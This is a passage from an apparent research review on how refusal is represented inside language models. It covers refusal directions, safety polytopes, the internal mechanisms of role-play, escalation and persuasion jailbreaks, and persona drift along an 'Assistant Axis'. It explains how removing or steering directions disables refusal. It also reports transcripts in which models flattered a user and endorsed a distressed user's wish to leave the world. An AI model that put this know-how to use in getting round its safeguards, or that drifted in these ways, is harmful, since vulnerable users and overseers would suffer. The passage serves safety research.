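Son and colleagues' transfer test is more informative. A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls also separated unknowable questions from theirs, with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on unknowable questions was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on unsafe requests, where guessing would give 50. The representations of the two kinds of refusal diverged sharply in the last layers, where the direction for unknowable questions was associated with words about availability and the direction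 for unsafe requests with words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that steering changes the stated reason more than the rate of refusal, though the evidence for the order of the two steps is mainly correlations between layers.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both cause and suppress a behaviour. Control should improve with each added direction up to that number and then level off. They tested this for refusal with sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and counted an intervention as successful only if the reply remained coherent.

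One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. Even five directions did not reliably control what Wang and colleagues call refusal in general contexts, where an instruction tells the model to refuse whatever the subject. The method may account for some of this gap, because they obtained the general directions by contrasting replies and the safety directions by contrasting requests. The tests were also small, with 50 requests in each setting, and removing three or more directions began to damage Qwen's fluency.

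Most of these results are compatible. Wang and colleagues measured how few directions are enough to control safety refusals, while Wollschläger and colleagues looked for how many different directions can control them. One direction can be enough even if many others would work equally well. The evidence does contradict the broader idea that a single direction controls every kind of refusal, because models can still refuse due to ignorance, inability or an explicit instruction after a safety direction is removed.

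Researchers disagree about whether the different directions reflect one mechanism or several. Joad and colleagues see them as mixtures of shared components that act as a single control, while Wollschläger and colleagues present evidence of independent mechanisms within safety refusal alone. Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement, because averages over ordinary prompts pick up what a model usually does, while an optimiser can find routes that ordinary prompts rarely use.

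### A boundary in activation space

A direction measures how strongly something is present, but it doesn't set a limit on it. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) built an internal constraint by defining a region that activations must not leave, which they call a safety polytope.

A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as a cube. Each side comes from an inequality

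φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

where f is a list of features computed from the activation, φₖ is a direction and ξₖ is a threshold. All the points that satisfy one inequality form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface. The safe region is the part of space that satisfies all the inequalities at once. A direction with a single threshold is therefore the simplest case, with only one side.

The two-dimensional example in the table shows what more sides can add to the safe region. Suppose the first feature measures violence, the second measures intrusion on privacy, and the safe region requires each to be at most 4. For comparison, the table gives each text's score along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

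| Invented text | Violence | Intrusion | Score along the direction | In the safe region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | No |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 5 | 4.6 | No |

Text B has the highest score but is the only one inside the region, so no threshold on this direction could separate the safe text from the unsafe ones. Subtracting twice the direction from every activation brings A and C inside the region, but it also changes B, which needed no correction. The polytope method instead makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequalities, which moves A to (4, 1) and C to (1, 4) and leaves B unchanged.

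Chen and colleagues learned the directions and thresholds from texts labelled safe or unsafe. Training pushed safe texts inside every boundary and unsafe texts across at least one. Individual boundaries came to correspond to different kinds of harm, even though the texts were not labelled by type of harm. They tested the method on Llama2-7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B against nine kinds of attack. Moving activations back inside the boundaries reduced the success rate of attacks more than most of the other defences did, without lowering scores on a test of general knowledge.

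Activations cross a boundary when a learned score exceeds its threshold. The researchers added this check from outside the model, and crossing a boundary doesn't mean that the model refuses. An unmodified model can produce unsafe text while its activations are well outside the polytope.

The classifier's success is also only weak evidence that safe activations naturally form this shape. Flat sides make the boundary easier to interpret, but an ordinary neural classifier of similar size was more accurate in all three models, with 97 per cent against 91 in Llama2-7B, 93 against 91 in Ministral-8B and 88 against 84 in Qwen2-1.5B.

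Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, questioned both the number of sides and their flatness. They trained a separate boundary for each of 14 categories of harm. With random starting positions, the best number of planes in Qwen2-1.5B ranged from 5 to 25. When they extracted features with a sparse autoencoder instead, two planes were best for 10 of the 14 categories, and for 12 of 14 in the larger Qwen3.5-9B. The number of planes therefore depends partly on how researchers describe the activations. Two was also close to the smallest answer possible, because the procedure chose the number by measuring how well clusters separate, which requires at least two clusters.

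They also tried cone-shaped boundaries, in which a text counts as unsafe if its activation falls within a certain angle of an axis. These differ from the concept cones of Wollschläger and colleagues, which are sets of directions for controlling refusal. The curved boundaries tended to classify better than flat ones when unsafe activations clustered around a common direction. This is a reason to doubt that flat boundaries are the natural shape, but the study only tested classification of texts from the same dataset. It did not test attacks or whether moving an activation across a curved boundary changes what the model writes.

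### Harm or wording

Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from safety-testing datasets and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, so the resulting direction might partly track alarming words or the grammatical form of a request. The yoga example does not rule this out, since a direction can cause refusal and still carry information about style.

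Work on risk-taking shows that successful steering can be misleading about what a direction represents. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared a risk-taking direction with control directions. One control came from an instruction to produce a large quantity and used no risk vocabulary, but it steered behaviour more strongly than the risk direction did. A researcher who had tested only the risk direction could easily have concluded that it represented willingness to take risks.

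In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) give the most direct evidence that wording affects refusal separately from meaning. They took harmless requests that models wrongly refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

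They also took harmful requests that the models had previously answered and added a harm-related word that had nothing to do with the request, which raised refusal by 10 to 49 points. This increase is less clearly an effect of wording alone, because in a related test with harmless requests, nearly all the refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. The models were in effect responding to a different request.

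Zhang and colleagues combined each of 96 prompts with 24 harm-related words, and separately with 24 neutral words of matching length. They subtracted the activations for each matched pair to remove whatever the prompt contributed to both. Different harm words mostly shifted activations at the assistant-start tokens in the same direction. The shift at the position of the word itself was largely specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. The model seems to convert many different words into a common signal just before it replies.

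This direction also passed causal tests. Subtracting it removed 41 to 92 per cent of the refusal that an added word had caused, and adding it to the original requests raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points. A direction built entirely from differences between words can therefore control refusal. This means that the causal tests Arditi and colleagues used cannot by themselves show that a direction represents harm.

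*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), however, varied harm and alarming vocabulary separately and found that refusal depended mainly on harm, with keywords adding a small effect. Results from Son and colleagues also suggest that wording is not the main cause. The knowledge and safety directions remained strongly aligned even when refused prompts and controls shared a topic and sentence structure, so differences in format are unlikely to explain the alignment.

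Joad and colleagues tested whether a prompt's topic determines the kind of refusal. The prompts for each kind covered many topics, and politics and law appeared in all 11 kinds. When the researchers rewrote safety prompts as requests for abilities the model lacks, keeping the topics the same, the rebuilt direction raised refusals for inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Topic therefore did not determine the kind of refusal. But two of the six rewritings had no such effect, possibly because the harm was still obvious after rewording.

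The signal along the refusal direction thus depends mostly on harm, but particular words can also raise or lower it. A context could weaken refusal by making the request appear less harmful to the model or just by changing the vocabulary, and it would be hard to tell which from a score along this direction alone.

### What "constraint-like" can mean

A representation is constraint-like if it tracks restraint and altering it changes restraint. The refusal direction meets both conditions for safety refusals in the open models tested so far, so it is reasonable to call it part of what constrains these models. It is not the whole constraint, because other directions can have the same effect and other kinds of refusal can continue without it. A model may also represent harm separately from refusal, so weakening this direction might not change what the model represents as harmful.

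The word "constraint" can also suggest a fixed limit that a model must not cross. None of these experiments showed such a limit in an unmodified model. Zhang and colleagues found that average refusal rose steadily as they added more of their direction. This suggests a gradual effect, but the average can rise steadily even if each request switches abruptly to refusal. For example, if ten requests switch at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of steering, each extra unit turns one more request into a refusal and raises the average by 10 percentage points. To tell whether the change is gradual or abrupt, researchers would have to steer the same request in small steps and sample many replies at each step. A fixed limit would also have to lie at the same value for different requests.

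The experiments compared replies with and without an intervention, and found that changing the refusal direction changes behaviour. They did not test whether the model counteracts the change while the intervention continues, and they don't show how long the effects last. Calling the direction "constraint-like" therefore doesn't imply that the model resists changes to it. Evidence of resistance would require a signal that grows in response to the disturbance and pushes activations back towards their usual state, and a further experiment showing that this recovery fails when researchers block the signal.

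## What happens inside a model when a prompt turns refusal into compliance

A jailbreak could keep the model from representing the request as harmful, or it could leave that representation in place but stop it from leading to refusal. If the representation remains, a developer can monitor the model's activations for it and block the request even when the model would comply. This defence fails if the model doesn't represent the request as harmful.

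To distinguish whether a model represents a request as harmful from whether it refuses, researchers need a harmfulness direction that tracks only the first. The difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests does not isolate this direction, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones.

### Evidence that jailbreaks hide the harm

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) argue that jailbreaks weaken a model's representation of harm. They combined 352 harmful requests with 26 types of jailbreak and tested seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between a model's activations for the same requests with and without the jailbreak.

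In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different types of jailbreak pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. The researchers then tested vectors on jailbreaks that had succeeded, most of them of a different type from the vector. Subtracting the vector while the model ran cut the average success rate from 100 per cent to between 0 and 14 per cent, depending on the model and the vector. Subtracting random vectors of the same length left it at 57 to 71 per cent. Even a vector computed from near-gibberish strings worked against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, so very different jailbreaks seem to change activations in a common way.

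To test whether this common change was a weaker representation of harm, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one that kept most of the words. They used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as a harmfulness direction. At the end of the request, activations were less similar to this direction for successful jailbreaks than for harmful requests without a jailbreak. The drop was clear in most models but much smaller in MPT 7B.

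Jailbreaks that caused a larger drop in similarity were not always more successful. One of the two types with the largest drops worked on only 30 to 63 per cent of requests, while another type with a smaller drop worked on about 96 per cent in Qwen1.5 14B. The researchers therefore removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction test. If a weaker representation of harm were all that the jailbreaks had in common, the modified vectors should work no better than random ones.

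| Model | Success after subtracting the whole vector | After subtracting the vector without its harm component | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

In three of the models, the vectors lost much of their effect without the harm component but still worked better than random vectors. In MPT 7B, they lost almost none of it. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing the harm component is a central mechanism in most of the models, but not the only one.

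This conclusion depends on whether their direction represents harm. They checked this by adding the direction to harmless requests, which made the models refuse, but a direction that represented only refusal would pass the same test.

### Separating harm from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last assistant-start token in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At both positions, the model has processed the user's whole message.

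Without the assistant-start tokens, which mark where the model's reply begins, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100 to 85 per cent in Llama 2, from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama 3 and from 98 to 81 per cent in Qwen2. The requests had not changed, so part of the computation that produces refusal must have taken place at those tokens.

The researchers used the models' mistakes to find out what each position encodes. For each layer, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it accepted. They then compared these averages with the activations for harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. If a position encodes harm, an accepted harmful request should be closer there to the average for refused harmful requests. If the position encodes refusal, the same request should be closer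 to the average for accepted harmless requests.

At the last token of the message, the mistakes mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last assistant-start token they grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. So a harmful request that a model accepts can look harmful at one position and acceptable a few tokens later.

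Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one to harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised refusal to 94 per cent and the refusal direction to 100 per cent, at the best layer for each, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the two directions do different things.

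Their reply-inversion test separates recognizing harm from refusing by having the model answer affirmatively when it recognizes harm. The researchers show the model a user's request and ask whether it could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not, so the correct reply to a harmless request is the kind of word that begins a refusal.

| Direction added to a harmless request | Effect on an ordinary prompt | Effect on the question about harm |
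|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Causes refusal | Changes "No" to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Causes refusal | Mostly leaves "No" in place |

In the reverse test, subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the model reply that the requests could not cause harm, but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The results were similar for other wordings of the question and for the other models.

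The two effects in the table are more convincing together than separately. A direction that only made the word "Certainly" more likely would change the reply to the question about harm, but it should not make the model refuse ordinary requests. This argument is weaker for Llama 2 and Qwen2, where the harmfulness direction caused much less refusal than the refusal direction did. The test also can't rule out that the refusal direction contains some information about harm. If adding that direction also increased the representation of harm, the change could be hidden because the direction makes the model more likely to answer "No".

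Next, they measured harmfulness in successful jailbreaks by comparing the activation at the last token of the message with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, then averaging the result over all layers. The percentages below are the shares of harmful requests accepted by each model whose activations were still closer to the harmful average.

| How the model came to accept the request | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
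|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string of tokens | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Adversarial template around the request | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 42% | 65% | 75% |
| No jailbreak | 94% | 59% | 55% |

In all but one of these cases, most requests still registered as harmful. Persuasion was the most effective at keeping requests from registering as harmful in the two Llama models, but the templates did so more often in Qwen2. The internal effect therefore depends on more than the type of jailbreak. The percentages also depend on where the researchers drew the line between harmful and harmless. They put it midway between the averages, but acknowledged that the model's own boundary may lie elsewhere. Persuasive rewriting also changes the request itself, so a lower harm score could be accurate if the new version asks for something milder.

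### How role-play weakens the signal

Role-play jailbreaks usually leave the harmful request in plain view, so they are a good test of whether a model can represent harm without refusing. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* paired each of 920 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with a benign request written to match its topic, grammatical form and requested output. The researchers gave both versions to Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B, alone and inside each of four role-play prompts. Role-play reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 41–99 per cent to 0–10 per cent, depending on the model and test set.

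The researchers measured how strongly the models distinguished harmful from benign versions. Let r be the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for benign ones, without role-play, and let δ be the same difference with role-play. The score is

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. (The study also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) A score near 1 means that the difference is about as strong in its original direction as it was without role-play. A score near 0 means that little of it remains in that direction. The researchers computed the score once over the tokens of the request, where they call it harmfulness retention, and once over the assistant-start tokens, where they call it refusal transfer. Each place has its own r and δ.

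In an invented example with two-number activations, r is (3, 4) at both places, so r · r = 25. If δ at the request is (4, 2), the score is (12 + 8) / 25 = 0.8. If δ at the assistant-start tokens is (1, 0), the score is 3 / 25 = 0.12. The second score is low because δ is only a fifth as long as r and points in a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The score is the product of these two factors, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

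The next table gives the real scores for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. It separates requests that the model stopped refusing under role-play from those it still refused. Qwen3 has no scores in the second group because it no longer refused any of them.

| Place and outcome | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request, refusal lost | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
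| Request, refusal kept | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | – |
| Assistant start, refusal lost | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Assistant start, refusal kept | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 | – |

The score at the request is high whether or not the model refuses. At the assistant-start tokens, it is two to three times higher for requests that the model still refuses. The same pattern appeared on HarmBench, where scores at these tokens were 0.17 to 0.25 when the first three models stopped refusing and 0.35 to 0.40 when they did not. The researchers call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. The "relay" is a proposed link through which the distinction between harmful and benign requests influences refusal. The score fell because δ became shorter and changed direction, but the shortening was more consistently related to the loss of refusal.

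The high scores at the request are weaker evidence than they seem that the model still represents the request as harmful. A harmful request and its benign counterpart contain some different words, and role-play does not change those words. They could keep the activations different even if the model no longer represented one request as harmful. The study does not claim to have independently validated what the difference in activations means. These models also process text from left to right, so role-play text after the request cannot affect activations at the request. Some of the gap in scores between the two positions therefore results from the order of the text.

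Comparing kept and lost refusals avoids both problems because the measurements come from the same place in both groups. Some groups were small because the models still refused few requests. But when the researchers used a common r and left out role-play prompts with fewer than 20 kept refusals, gaps of 0.22 to 0.45 remained. They also removed a short default instruction from the role-play prompts for the Llama and Qwen models, which could have affected those results, but Gemma had no such instruction in either condition and showed the same pattern.

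On AdvBench, even requests that the models still refused had lost about 70 per cent of their original score. A low score therefore makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

### Restoring refusal, and its cost

The researchers then tested whether the change at the assistant-start tokens affects refusal. Their repair adds r − δ, the part of the original difference that role-play removed, to the activations at these tokens in a harmful role-play prompt. In the invented example, r − δ is (3, 4) − (1, 0) = (2, 4).

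At the best layer and strength for each role-play prompt, the repair made the first three models refuse 71 to 100 per cent of the requests they had stopped refusing. In Qwen3, it raised refusal on AdvBench by 99 to 100 percentage points for two role-play prompts but by only 0.2 points for another. In the opposite test, removing r from plain harmful requests made the first three models stop refusing in 56 to 97 per cent of cases, while refusal in Qwen3 fell by at most 34 points.

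These results show that the assistant-start activations can influence refusal. The high figures are probably inflated, because the researchers tested the repair on the same requests they had used to compute it and reported the best of many settings. They describe this part of the work as exploratory.

A second experiment used separate requests for building and testing the edits. It divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and a final set of instructions, and measured how adding each part changed the average activation. In prompts without a persona, undoing the change from the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points across the four models. But it also raised refusal of the benign requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma, so the edits had made the models more likely to refuse in general. The study reports this side effect for the edits to single parts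 and not for the repair, but the repair could have a similar one because it also adds one fixed vector to every prompt.

The three parts of a role-play prompt had much larger effects together than alone. Across the first three models, harmful compliance was 14 per cent with no role-play, 18 to 26 per cent with any one part and 80 per cent with all three. Two combinations of parts had the same refusal rate, 24 per cent, but harmful compliance was 51 per cent with one and 66 per cent with the other. The remaining replies were neither refusals nor harmful help. A judge model marked about one in six of the labels in this experiment as uncertain, so small differences between combinations are not reliable.

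In Llama-3.1 8B, the researchers found a much narrower intervention, which changes only three attention heads (the units that work in parallel within an attention component). Replacing these heads' output with their output from the same prompt without its scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56 points and raised refusal of benign requests by only 0.4 points. However, only 14 per cent of replies to the benign requests were useful even before the heads' output was replaced, so the test is weak evidence of how the intervention would affect a model that was working well.

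They also tried to trace how these heads affect the reply. If the heads worked through a particular later component, holding that component at its original output should weaken their effect. In several cases it did, but holding nearby control components weakened the effect similarly. The study therefore established that some components influence refusal, but not the path between them. In particular, it did not show that a weakened harm signal travels from the request to the assistant-start tokens and causes the model to stop refusing.

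The pattern of scores also appeared in other settings. In Llama-3.1 70B, one of the role-play prompts raised harmful compliance from 2.5 to 34 per cent. Requests that went from refusal to harmful compliance scored 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the assistant-start tokens, while refused requests scored 0.17 at the assistant-start tokens. On AdvBench, letting Qwen3 write out its reasoning before answering lowered harmful compliance only from 97 to 91 per cent.

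### Gradual escalation

Some jailbreaks never state the harmful request openly. In gradual escalation, a user begins with innocent questions and moves towards a harmful goal over several turns, often by referring to the model's earlier replies. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied this in Llama 3 8B and in a version that other researchers had trained to disrupt its own representations of harmful text. Automated escalation succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts against the hardened version. In an earlier test, various single-message attacks had succeeded in 3.8 per cent of attempts on average.

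Bullwinkel and colleagues analysed five successful escalations to see how the conversation affects the model's representations. They kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model read. A probe trained on single exchanges classified each token of the reply as harmful or benign. The probe was more than 99 per cent accurate on held-out single exchanges.

The probe classified fewer tokens of the same reply as harmful when more of the conversation was in context. The largest drop usually came when the researchers added just one earlier turn. When they replaced the conversation with a direct statement of the harmful goal, the reply's representation moved back towards the harmful examples. The researchers suggest that each step looks benign given what came before, so the model never reaches a state in which it would refuse.

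The probe's readings were nearly identical when the researchers put the whole conversation, including the earlier replies, into a single user message. The content of the conversation therefore seems to matter more than whether the model treats those replies as its own.

This is evidence that a context can hide harm, but it was measured at a different point in the text than the evidence on role-play. The probe read the tokens of an existing reply, whereas the decision to answer comes before the reply. Its readings may help explain why a model doesn't stop halfway through a harmful answer, but they don't show what the model represented when it began. The probe was also trained only on single exchanges, so it might have classified long conversations as benign simply because they were unlike the harmful examples in its training data.

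### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averaging over many jailbreaks can hide the fact that they work for different reasons. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore look for the smallest set of changes to a model's activations that would make a particular jailbreak fail. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. It copies small parts of the activations from the refused version into the jailbroken one until the model refuses.

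The possible changes come from a sparse autoencoder, so each one concerns a single learned component at a single token. Since testing all of them would take too long, LOCA estimates their effects. It first measures the gap between the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply in the two versions. For each possible change, it then computes

estimated change in the gap = (g · v) × ((h₀ − hⱼ) · v)

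where v is the direction of the component, h₀ and hⱼ are the activations in the refused and jailbroken versions, and g gives the rate at which the gap changes as hⱼ changes. If the gap falls by 0.5 for each unit along v, and the refused version is 4 units higher on that component, the estimate is −0.5 × 4 = −2. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, recalculates all the estimates and repeats the process. Recalculating matters because one change can alter the effect of another.

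Kumar and Ahuja tested 50 jailbreaks on four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In Llama-3.1 8B, about six changes on average were enough to restore refusal. Two earlier methods, which select all changes at once and apply each to every token, often failed to restore it even with 20 changes.

The locations of the changes fit the work on token positions. In early layers, the most effective changes were at the tokens of the request, while in later layers they were almost entirely at punctuation marks and the template tokens after the request. Plausibly, the model first represents features of the request where they occur and later collects the information used for the reply at the template tokens. This is an inference from where interventions work best at each layer rather than from tracing the information as it moves.

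A short list of changes also may not fully explain why the jailbreak worked. LOCA finds changes that are enough to restore refusal, but another set might work equally well. The interpretation depends on the autoencoder too. For the Gemma models, the researchers used autoencoders trained on text like that used in pre-training. Such autoencoders generally lack a good component for refusing harmful requests, so LOCA may have to describe refusal through several less direct components.

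### Why the studies disagree

Token position probably explains much of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues list an earlier version of Ball and colleagues' work among studies that read activations at the last template token. They argue that jailbroken and harmless requests may look alike there simply because the model is about to accept both. In that case, part of the drop in the harm signal that Ball and colleagues describe is really a drop in the refusal signal. When Ball and colleagues instead averaged activations over all the tokens of the request, the drop was smaller in every model except MPT 7B. This fits the criticism, though averaging would also dilute a harm signal concentrated near the end.

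Two studies can also use the word "request" for different token positions. The role-play study uses it only for the tokens of the original harmful request, some of which come before parts of the jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues measure at the last token of the whole user message, which comes after the entire jailbreak. Their results are therefore better evidence that a model still represents harm after reading the text that makes it comply.

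Whether the model recognises a request as harmful also depends on the type of prompt. According to Kumar and Ahuja, a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues found that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90 per cent of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues point out that the study covered only two types of jailbreak and one model. Adding an optimised string leaves the request intact, whereas persuasion rewrites it and escalation may never state it. Persuasion and escalation therefore provide more opportunity to hide harm. The evidence so far mostly fits this pattern, except for the results with templates in Qwen2.

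A single harmfulness direction may also be too simple. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. An average direction could therefore miss some of the harm in a particular request. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that removing harmfulness in their own test could have left some of it behind. The part of their jailbreak vectors that still worked after the removal might include this remaining harmfulness.

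Jailbreaks that dictate the form of an answer can work without disguising the request. Ball and colleagues tested several, such as demands for a fixed data format or a particular style, which worked on 26 to 99 per cent of requests in the four easily jailbroken models. In the role-play study, the final instructions about the task and output, without any persona or scenario, raised harmful compliance from 14 to 26 per cent. The conflict between objectives that Wei and colleagues described may explain these results. If so, the model could still represent the harm when it complies.

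Yet a vector from one of these style demands was among the best at reversing other types of jailbreak, reducing their average success to below 1 per cent in all four models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the readings used to compute it mainly reflect refusal. If so, jailbreaks that hide harm and jailbreaks that leave it visible could produce similar vectors, because both end with the model about to comply. Asking the model whether the request could cause harm, with the jailbreak still in place, would help to distinguish the two kinds of jailbreak.

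## How conversations move a model away from its default persona

All the jailbreaks described so far aim to get a harmful answer. A model can also lose some of its restraint when the user isn't seeking one, for instance when a lonely user confides in it or asks what it is like to be an AI. On the persona account, text that evokes a character other than the Assistant can weaken restraint without mentioning harm.

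Researchers already knew that models slip out of assigned roles. In a 2024 experiment cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues asked whether the default Assistant is also a role that a model can slip out of.

### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

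The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With another model's help, they wrote 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to ghost and hive, and five instructions for playing each one. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, for a total of 1,200 replies per role. The researchers chose questions that would draw different answers from different characters, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. The models also answered these questions without an assigned role, with either a neutral instruction or none.

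A judge model marked whether each reply stayed fully in role. For every role with at least ten such replies, the researchers averaged the activations over all the replies' tokens to get a role vector. The Assistant Axis is a difference in means:

Assistant Axis = average default activation − average of the fully role-playing vectors

Activations that score high along the axis resemble the model's default state, while those that score low resemble role-play in general.

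Subtraction always produces some direction, so the formula alone does not show that the Assistant Axis matters much in the model. Principal component analysis gives better evidence. It finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and it uses no information about which character is the default. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and it closely resembled the Assistant Axis. The default Assistant lay almost at one end, only 3 per cent of the range away from the most extreme role. It was not close to either end of any of the next nine directions. The persona directions from this analysis accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during replies to ordinary chat messages, and the rest probably reflects subject and wording.

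When the researchers told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the Chinese laboratory that developed it. When they steered it along the axis away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Strong steering in that direction made Llama and Gemma mystical and theatrical. Steering towards the Assistant made all three models less harmful under jailbreaks that assign a persona, mostly because they redirected the question towards a harmless answer. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The axis therefore seems to affect self-restraint more than refusal, and counting only refusals would have missed most of the effect.

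To test whether post-training creates the axis, Lu and colleagues extracted it from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the matching base models. The steered models completed "My job is to" with supportive professions, such as therapy and consulting, more often and with religious vocations less often. The axis apparently already represented helpful human characters before post-training added other associations, such as being an AI.

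This fits the persona account, and it matters for how firmly restraint can hold, because a conversation can presumably still bring out the ghost and prophet personas too.

### Which conversations cause drift

To see whether ordinary conversations have this effect, the researchers had other models play the user in four settings: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI. For each setting they wrote five user characters with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran the experiment with three models as the user and recorded where the tested model's replies fell on the axis.

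Coding and writing conversations moved the models slightly but kept them within the Assistant's usual range. The models drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, regardless of which model was being tested and which played the user.

Models stayed close to the default Assistant persona after messages that asked for bounded tasks, technical answers, editing or practical instructions. They moved away from it when users disclosed painful feelings, pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded descriptions of felt experience or asked for prose in a particular voice. Requests for writing help can therefore have either effect, depending on whether the user wants a tighter paragraph or a narrator with a personality. The user's latest message predicted well how close the reply would be to the Assistant persona, which is relevant to how long drift lasts.

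A score along the axis could partly reflect the subject of the conversation, because these conversations, unlike the role experiment, did not hold the questions constant. A reply about grief will differ from a reply about a spreadsheet whichever persona the model adopts. Individual transcripts suggest that behaviour changes as well. In one, a simulated user insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern-matcher. Qwen hedged at first, but many turns later it called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" and dismissed their family's worries. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and did not recognise the emergency.

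Coding may protect the default persona less well than the simulations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a real coding session with 1,242 user turns. At up to 12 points in the session, they gave each model a stretch of the transcript, told it to set the coding aside and asked it something personal, such as its favourite programming language. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's usual manner. In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real transcript than after meaningless filler of equal length.

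The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed about whether the average score had risen or fallen. The models' manner and readiness to voice preferences changed, but their answers about what they are barely did. In the 23-model test, Claude had carried out the session, so most of the models were also continuing another model's words.

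These results are consistent with the simulations, which measured activations while the model was still helping with code. The results suggest that a model can stay near its default persona during a task and still describe itself differently when the subject changes.

### Why distance alone does not determine harm

To test whether drift is linked to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 innocuous questions to make 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, each in a separate run, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer. This rate tended to be higher when the model's first reply lay further from the Assistant end of the axis. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so a linear relationship accounts for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation.

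Harmful answers also depend partly on which character replaces the Assistant. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon led to more harmful answers. Very different activations can have the same score because the axis reduces each one to a single number. With an axis of (1, 0), for example, the activations (2, 5) and (2, −5) both score 2.

Harmful answers very rarely followed a reply near the Assistant end, but they followed distant replies in some roles and not in others. A reading near the Assistant end is therefore good evidence of safety, though a distant one is only weak evidence of danger. The correlation also doesn't show that distance causes harm, because the role instruction could have produced both the distance and the harmful answer.

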